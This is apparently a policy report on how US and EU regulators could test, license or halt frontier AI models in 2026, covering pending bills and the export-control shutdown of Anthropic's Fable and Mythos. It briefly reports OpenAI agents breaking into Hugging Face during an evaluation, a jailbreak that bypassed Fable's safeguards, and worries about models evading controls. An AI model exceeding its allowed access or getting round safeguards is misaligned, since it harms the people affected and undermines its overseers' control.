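The top ordinary federal salary in Washington, which IFP uses in its estimates, was $195,200 in 2025. Leading AI developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. Federal agencies can pay more than that salary for some scientific and senior posts, and IFP thinks CAISI would need to do so for its team leaders. Some researchers will accept less money for public service, particularly for a year or two, so a regulator can partly make up for lower pay with short appointments and interesting work. Hiring delays are harder to fix. Federal agencies typically need about three months to hire someone, and a top-secret clearance often takes many more. An agency that started recruiting on the first day of a crisis would get little help from its new staff until the crisis was over.

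Cleared staff also need approved rooms and computers, because testing a model for nuclear or biological weapons knowledge can involve classified information that they may not handle anywhere else. UK AISI's experience showed that isolated networks are just as important for testing AI agents. In the spring of 2026, the US government was short of even basic access to models. CISA, the agency that protects critical infrastructure, still did not have Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

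A regulator with expert staff and good facilities could still learn nothing if a developer refused to cooperate. The European Commission is better placed than CAISI to compel cooperation. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has let the Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, far more than any American disclosure law allows.

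Writing rules is probably the slowest part of a regulator's job. For a major rule, the White House can take up to 90 days to review the proposal, and the public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment. The White House can take another 90 days to review the final version, and the rule then normally waits 60 days before taking effect. These steps can take ten months, not counting the time officials spend drafting the rule and answering comments. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14.

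An agency can skip the comment period if it has "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read this exception narrowly. Congress could authorize an AI regulator in advance to issue temporary rules that take effect at once and expire unless the agency completes the normal process. Officials could also draft rules for foreseeable emergencies and keep them ready. Either method could cut the delay from years to weeks, though the second would work only for dangers that someone had predicted.

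The Supreme Court weakened regulators' legal position in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch, a requirement the statute did not clearly address. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that practice, so judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may still consider the agency's view.

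Suppose a statute regulates anyone who "develops" a frontier model, and the regulator decides that this includes a company that heavily modifies someone else's. Before 2024, a court would probably have upheld that reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge preferred another. Now the regulator loses if the judge thinks another reading is better, and companies may wait years to learn whether the law covers them. This change matters most for agencies applying old laws to AI, because the legislators who wrote those laws could not have had such models in mind.

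Congress can avoid much of the problem by authorizing the agency to define a statute's terms within stated limits. The Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that statutes can give agencies this kind of discretion. The limits must be clear, because courts are skeptical when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance without plain authorization. This is a strong argument for passing a carefully written statute early, since judges are now less willing to let officials stretch an old one during a crisis.

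### Capture by industry and political interference

An agency can have all these resources and still use them badly. It may come to serve the companies it oversees, which political scientists call regulatory capture, or politicians may use it for their own ends.

CAISI is exposed to capture partly because it needs developers' consent to test their models. If its staff embarrass a company, they may not see its next model. The center also has a promotional role. NIST says the center's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This gives it a reason to be more outspoken about faults in Chinese models than in American ones. IFP suggests that a new nonprofit foundation could channel industry money to NIST, but that would add another pressure, because companies could withhold donations if they disliked the results. A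 compulsory fee, like the one New York will charge large developers, is safer for that reason.

The movement of staff between industry and government is harder to judge. UK AISI's chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have held senior posts at leading laboratories or universities. Such people may sympathize too readily with former colleagues, but they also know where a developer might hide a weakness, and the institute could not do its job without them. Rules that keep staff from evaluating a recent employer, or from joining a company soon after testing its models, would reduce the risk of bias while still letting the institute hire from industry.

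The evidence of political interference in 2026 is more direct. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. Budd (2026) asked officials to let the center keep publishing, arguing that open results help researchers and businesses, for instance by warning them of security flaws in Chinese models. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported, based on unnamed sources, that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center was "tiny", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

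That last claim needs qualifying, because the center evidently still publishes some work. NIST's list of its recent work includes the draft guidance on uplift, advice on responding to incidents during training and testing, and material on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. It matters more to the public whether the center publishes its findings on the leading American models.

The White House could have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Details of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals, and a president is entitled to supervise the executive branch. But officials could withhold the dangerous details and still publish which models they tested, for how long, by what methods, and whether the developer fixed the problems. Without that information, nobody outside can tell whether a model's release was delayed because the model was dangerous or because the president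 was displeased with its developer. One person with access to the White House can also have a lot of influence in such a system. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR, links the May postponement of the June order to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

Writing CAISI into law, with a published testing policy and its own budget line, would make interference more visible and somewhat harder. The center would still not be independent, because the president could choose its leaders. UK AISI offers a different protection because American officials cannot tell it what to publish. It already tests many of the same models, though developers can still decide whether to give it access.

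## Licensing and the power to stop a model

When testers find a danger, someone needs the authority to act on it. Licensing requires a company to get approval before releasing or training a model. A halting order requires a company to stop releasing, using or training a particular model. As of early December 2026, no federal statute created either power specifically for frontier models.

OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS recounts, before legislators turned to published safety frameworks. The incidents of summer 2026 revived interest in stronger controls. By September, Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Four detailed proposals were circulating by December:

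- **The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
- **The MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.
- **The SAFE AI Act.** This is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.
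- **Anthropic's draft.** The company circulated it privately in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16.

As of September, H.R. 9925 was still in the House committees that received it in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so these bills are mainly starting points for the next Congress.

### Approval before release or intervention afterwards

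The two approaches differ most when the government does nothing. A licensing law keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, while a law that only lets officials order a halt allows the company to release the model unless an official steps in. Legislators can also combine the two, as the 1938 drug law did by letting an application take effect if officials did not act within 60 days.

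MONITOR would create a full licensing system that requires approval before any release. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Private verification organizations would evaluate the models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

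FRONTIER relies on intervention, although one provision looks like a license. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model until it has paid a fee and filed a statement naming its owners and contacts. The provision does not require the developer to pass a safety test. The penalty for breaking the rule is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

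SAFE combines the two approaches. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy said companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

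The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, which some advocates consider essential. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including ARI asked for mandatory standards written by the government rather than the companies. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI governance (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026), including a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Cantwell would normally become the committee's chair in January, so her views may matter more than those of most bill sponsors.

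### Release, internal use and training

A power to block only the release of a model would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation. Developers also use unreleased models in their own work, and thieves can steal them.

The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. SAFE requires tests before both internal use and release. Anthropic's draft covers "release or use", while MONITOR requires approval at release.

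The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying an advanced model. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, calls the bill a great first step but objects that companies would not have to tell the government anything before training a model or using it internally. In September 2026, Solender reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

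Training is the hardest stage to license, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. An official would have to judge the application by the computing power involved, the company's security and forecasts of what the model might be able to do. Stopping a training run is simpler, since developers save their progress regularly and can resume later, but it could still be expensive. If a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, every idle day costs $4.8 million, and a 45-day suspension costs $216 million unless the company can use the chips for something else.

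### Proof, judges and appeals

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with AI models. In the earlier example of a rare dangerous ability, testers who tried 100 times had about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If they find nothing and the company has to prove that the model is safe, a regulator can reply that 100 attempts are too few. A government that has to prove the model is dangerous would have no evidence to give a judge.

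Licensing normally puts the burden on the company. The July FRONTIER Act puts it on the Commerce secretary, who could act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk". Rep. Trahan's office describes the procedure:

1. After a preliminary determination, the secretary can issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
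2. For a final order, the secretary must make a written finding. This order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.
3. Each order must explain its basis and the conditions for ending it. Once the company meets them or the risk passes, the secretary must lift the order.
4. The company can demand a fast hearing within the department, at which the secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and, after that, to the appeals court there.

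A provisional order followed by a final one could therefore stop a model for 135 days before the secretary needed a new finding. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. That is only about 5% of what Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Willful violations would also be crimes, punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. The threat of prison would probably deter executives more than the fine.

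Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge decide whether to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition the court and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

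In June, an order the government never published cut a company off from its own market overnight. That company has good reason to want a judge involved, and courts can issue temporary orders within days. The draft's instructions to the judge are harder to defend. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. A judge deciding on an ordinary injunction would weigh both.

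The evaluators are another weak point. They could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim, though, credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised revisions after the criticism.

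The sponsors of SAFE promise "due process". Even if a statute has no provision for appeals, a company can usually challenge a final agency decision in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The judge reviews whether the agency acted lawfully and reasonably, and usually gives it some leeway on technical facts. The government can meet this test much more easily than the one in Anthropic's draft, which calls for a fresh decision. A challenge under the Act also takes months or longer, and the agency's decision stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it.

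Legislators also disagree about which department should hold the power. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would give it to Homeland Security, which would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Homeland Security includes CISA and has more experience with emergencies, while Commerce has the government's main AI testers.

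### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE is the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly. The worry is that human supervisors might not keep up with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and these then do research even faster. Under SAFE, CAISI could require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". These powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

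Limits on capabilities would be hard to apply in advance. Suppose a company agrees that the length of the software tasks its best model can complete will at most double in six months. Its current model can handle tasks that take a person 10 hours. The company trains a new one, expecting it to manage 18 hours, but tests show that it can manage 30. The company has broken the limit before anyone could have known. CAISI could forbid the company to use the model, but someone could still steal the weights. Limits based on test scores would also give companies a reason to test their models badly.

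Limits on inputs, such as computing power or the number of AI agents doing research, are easier to obey because a company knows in advance what it plans to use. But a better training method could produce a sudden jump in ability with the same computing power. The oversight requirement might be the most practical. If AI agents proposed 1,000 experiments a day and a person spent ten minutes checking each, the company would need about 21 full-time reviewers. At 10,000 experiments a day, it would need more than 200. The rule would therefore slow research, which is partly its purpose.

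Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim calls the wait the bill's biggest problem. If a president signed it on July 1, 2027, most of its requirements would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next presidential inauguration. Opponents would have those 18 months to weaken or repeal them.

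The delay would give officials the time they need to hire evaluators and write standards, though temporary rules like those described earlier could shorten it. As drafted, SAFE would give the secretary the bill's most forceful power long before the evaluators who could advise on its use were in place. Winter and Bullock recommend roughly the opposite order, with expertise first.

### One dangerous model, a week before release

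Suppose that a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue plans to release a model in seven days. Its own testers discover that the model can guide a moderately skilled attacker through shutting down the computers of many hospitals at once. If each proposal were law and fully in effect, the government's options would be:

| Proposal | What the government could do | What would justify it | How soon |
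|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Suspend the release, internal use or further development | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | Within days of learning about the problem |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse to approve the release | The company's failure to obtain approval | At once, if it has not yet approved the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Block the release, or issue an emergency order | An unacceptably dangerous model; for an emergency order, "serious and immediate danger" | At once, if its evaluators know about the problem |
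| Anthropic's draft | Ask a federal judge to prohibit release or use | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | When the judge rules |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Demand information and test the model | The model's coverage by the program | Before release, but a bad result would not itself block it |

The table assumes the government knows about the problem, but under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer might not have to report it in time. Finding a dangerous ability in a test is not a "critical safety incident", so the 72-hour reporting deadline would not apply. The developer's summaries of risks from internal use are due only every three months, and its public report on the model's risks is not due until the day of release.

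A warning would most likely come from the independent verification organization that each of the largest developers would have to hire. If the organization concluded on the first day that the risk was imminent, it would have up to 72 hours to alert the Commerce secretary, who would then have four days to act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that nothing would oblige the secretary to act. The secretary could halt any frontier developer's model, but only about five companies are large enough to need a verification organization. The new office that receives reports would have no subpoena power, and the bill does not fund the office.

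The first compulsory warning might also not come until about a year and a half after the bill became law. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules for verification organizations, and developers would have a year to hire one after the first suitable organization got its license.

Anthropic's draft also gives evaluators 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report an imminent danger. The Commerce Department would then have the remaining four days to prepare a detailed petition and persuade a judge. It might manage this if the evidence were clear and its staff had prepared for such a case, but probably not if they were learning about the model from scratch.

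The department would also have to show that the possible harm was large enough. FRONTIER uses nearly the same threshold as the state disclosure laws: 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion, by a US government estimate, but much of that was lost business and disrupted work, and lawyers could argue for months about how much was property damage. An attack on hospitals might meet the test more easily because patients could die, but officials would have to rely on a prediction of those deaths.

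The July bill offers another way to stop the model. It requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and lets the US attorney general ask a court for an injunction to make them comply. State attorneys general who choose to receive the developers' reports could ask for the same kind of injunction. If the hospital model's developer had promised in its framework not to release a model with such abilities, the court could enforce that promise without finding an imminent catastrophe. This option depends on how specific the developer's promises are.

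### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act lets companies release general-purpose models without a license or other prior approval, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the models afterwards. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

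These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them. The Commission can evaluate a model with the help of outside experts if the documents it requests do not show whether the company has complied, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can require access to the model through the developer's online interface, or even access to the source code.

When an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where it considers this necessary and appropriate. Under the act, these are requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company taking in $68 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in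 late 2026. The company can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission would have trouble stopping the hospital model within a week. It normally has to give the company at least ten working days to respond before it takes a measure, though it can shorten this in an urgent case. A withdrawal would apply only in the EU, so customers elsewhere could keep using the model. The act mostly excludes models that a company uses only internally, whereas FRONTIER and SAFE cover them.

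Much of the system depends on voluntary commitments. The Commission has approved a code of practice on how developers can meet their duties and published guidelines on how it interprets the act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that neither document binds companies or courts. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and will treat them with "increased trust". Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that refuse must still obey the act, but the Commission may have to argue with them about what the act's general terms require.

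It is unclear whether the Commission had used any of its new powers by early December 2026, four months after gaining them. It does not have to announce requests for documents. Withdrawing an American company's model would risk a dispute with the US government, which has made resisting foreign AI rules one of CAISI's official tasks.

### Delay, incumbents and political abuse

The first objection to licensing is that it would delay useful products. The same model that helps criminals hack hospitals can help hospitals find and repair their weaknesses, so a month's wait can leave hospitals more exposed. A license could partly solve this problem by allowing early release to trusted defenders, as Trump's June order does.

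How long approval delays a release depends on staffing. Suppose five developers each release six major models a year, and every evaluation takes six people three weeks. That is 540 person-weeks, or about 12 full-time employees, which CAISI could afford. If officials also had to approve significant updates, and each developer released 20 versions a year, the work would take 40 employees, nearly everyone CAISI's 2026 budget could pay for. A licensing law should therefore say precisely which changes need a new approval. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, because there are so few developers, government evaluations could be faster and more independent than evaluations by a new industry of private assessors.

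Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes private verification, has another objection to detailed rules. He argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "freezing them in place won't work" because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. He prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. He is right that a statute should not list particular tests, but an agency can update its tests without changing who has to pass them. Competing verifiers would also face the pressure toward leniency described earlier.

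Licensing can protect established companies too. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of revenue for a company with $68 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $100 million. OpenAI's early support for licensing is consistent with a wish to keep out competitors, though it does not prove one. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers. FRONTIER's heavier duties begin only when a company has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The $20 million would be at most 6% of such a company's average annual spending on AI development over that period. However, a small company that trained a dangerous model would face fewer checks under such an exemption.

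The most serious objection to licensing is the risk of political abuse, and the events of 2026 support it. *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes Anthropic's position before it released its Fable model in June. Official policy and public statements suggested that the company could release the model without permission. But Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk and disagreed with the administration about other AI policies, so, according to the essay, it was common sense to get explicit approval anyway.

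Supporters of licensing reply that this kind of informal approval is already a license, but one without the published standards and right of appeal that a statute could provide. Yet licensing would also make it easier for an official to punish a company by delaying a decision, which would give a judge little to review. To misuse a halting order under FRONTIER, the secretary would have to put false or weak reasons in writing and defend them at a hearing. Halting orders are therefore safer when companies have reason to distrust the government, but only if officials learn about dangerous models in time. Congress could require developers to send the government their test results several weeks before a release, without requiring government approval. The secretary would then see the hospital model's results before the final week, and the government would still have to justify stopping the model.

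An official can also abuse the power to halt a model by never using it. A secretary close to a developer could ignore a verification organization's warning. Sending Congress a copy of every order would not reveal this, because there would be no order to send. Congress could require the secretary to answer each warning in writing within a few days and send the answer to the relevant committees, which would at least leave a record.

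FRONTIER's sponsors also tried to prevent other officials from bypassing the procedure. The July text makes it the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes the bill as unusually promising. But an administration that wanted to avoid the written findings and hearings could give another reason for acting, such as keeping American technology away from foreign nationals. To prevent this, Congress would also have to limit the Commerce Department's existing export powers.

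## Emergency action under existing law: export controls

In June 2026, no federal statute gave officials a power designed to halt a frontier model, so the Commerce Department used export law to halt one. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on June 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. On June 12, the department barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic switched both off for everybody, and they stayed off for most customers until July 1.

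### The June 12 order

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on Friday, June 12, and the president agreed it was a problem, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that in their first call, officials asked for Fable to be taken down within 90 minutes and gave no details. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

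The government objected to both the model and the company's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says Anthropic did not take the request seriously, although officials had told it that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order. According to the same report, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

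Anthropic denied refusing to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later checked its claim about other models by testing older ones, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

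Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but its account is specific enough for other researchers to check. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also says that the abilities in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge. Officials offered much less technical detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have believed this and still considered the model too dangerous to leave online, but outsiders can't tell without seeing its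 findings.

### The terms of the settlement

Commerce loosened the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable until he withdrew the controls on both models on June 30.

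Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. The company says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic made four broader commitments as well:

- It would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
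- It would notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publication.
- It would set up teams to work on the government's security priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- It would work with other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing, and all of it may be good policy, but most of it had little to do with the flaw Amazon found. The June 2 order had described early access as voluntary, and Anthropic expanded that access while its best models were offline and it was preparing to go public. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, argues that the terms deserve careful scrutiny even though the immediate crisis is over.

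### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. It also covers some transfers inside the United States. If an engineer from India reads controlled source code in a San Francisco office, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to India. The rule applies to people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

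Commerce normally adds an item to its control list by writing a rule. In June it skipped that step and sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, explains in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that Commerce has often sent these letters to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers who might be involved in weapons programs. The letters are private, and public restrictions often follow them. Egan calls the June order's form familiar but its breadth "unprecedented", because it covered every foreign national in the world.

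Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on June 16, which let lawyers examine its legal basis in detail. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

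The order is most open to challenge on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

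Commerce could reply that access to a model sometimes gives away the technology. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because engineers can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they explained how to build a cyberattack tool. That would justify controls on those answers more easily than on the whole model.

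The order has other weaknesses. A provision about military intelligence in a few countries is an odd basis for a ban that applied to a Canadian hospital. Lutnick did not say which controlled items the models were necessary for, although the statutory definition of "technology" depends on this. He may also have skipped a required step, the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technologies. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two House members from each party asked him whether he had followed that process, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. Kessler later testified that "is informed" letters, unlike license decisions, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments.

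Legal opinion was divided but mostly skeptical. The day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, at least on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the letter's text, called it "novel and uncertain". The Cato Institute quotes two lawyers who think export rules suit single transfers of fixed information between known parties, a description that fits chatbots poorly.

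### Why a judge might never decide

A legally doubtful order can still be very hard to challenge. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to contest agency actions. They are left mainly with claims that the order violates the Constitution or that the department plainly exceeded its legal powers. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of a football game.

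Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its product on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued that the order went beyond what export and emergency-powers laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company was asking a judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to block.

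Courts also tend to give the government leeway on national security. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that some commentators were sure in March that judges would quickly throw out the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but it was still in force in June. When a federal judge examined the government's reasons, she found that "the record is slim", in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By then, about six months had passed since the government told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. A developer whose main product is offline cannot wait that long, so its practical remedy is to negotiate with the department that took the product offline.

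### From one letter to a general practice

OpenAI was affected next, although it received no export letter. On the day that Commerce partly released Mythos, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6, at first only to customers approved by the administration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Officials agreed to a wide release in July, after CAISI had tested the model and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

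CNBC then reported on July 17 that officials were deciding which companies could use new frontier models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. The report, reprinted as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed people. One said a new government program for finding and fixing software flaws, called Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of approving who gets access. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

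Both statements could be literally true. A company that accepted every request was making its own decision, but after June it knew what might happen if it refused. Kessler made the connection himself at the House hearing. When a member asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

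The arrangement also had practical faults. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies eager to become "trusted partners" in a program that outsiders did not understand. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June order had cut off cyber defenders in allied countries, and that the first organizations to get Mythos back were all American.

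In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was more open about the threat. He is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and handles its relations with AI companies. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep those companies in line, he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said Anthropic had been under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model, and that the administration would act with the same urgency again. Export controls are meant to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries, but Michael described them as a way to discipline American companies.

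### The same law applied to chips

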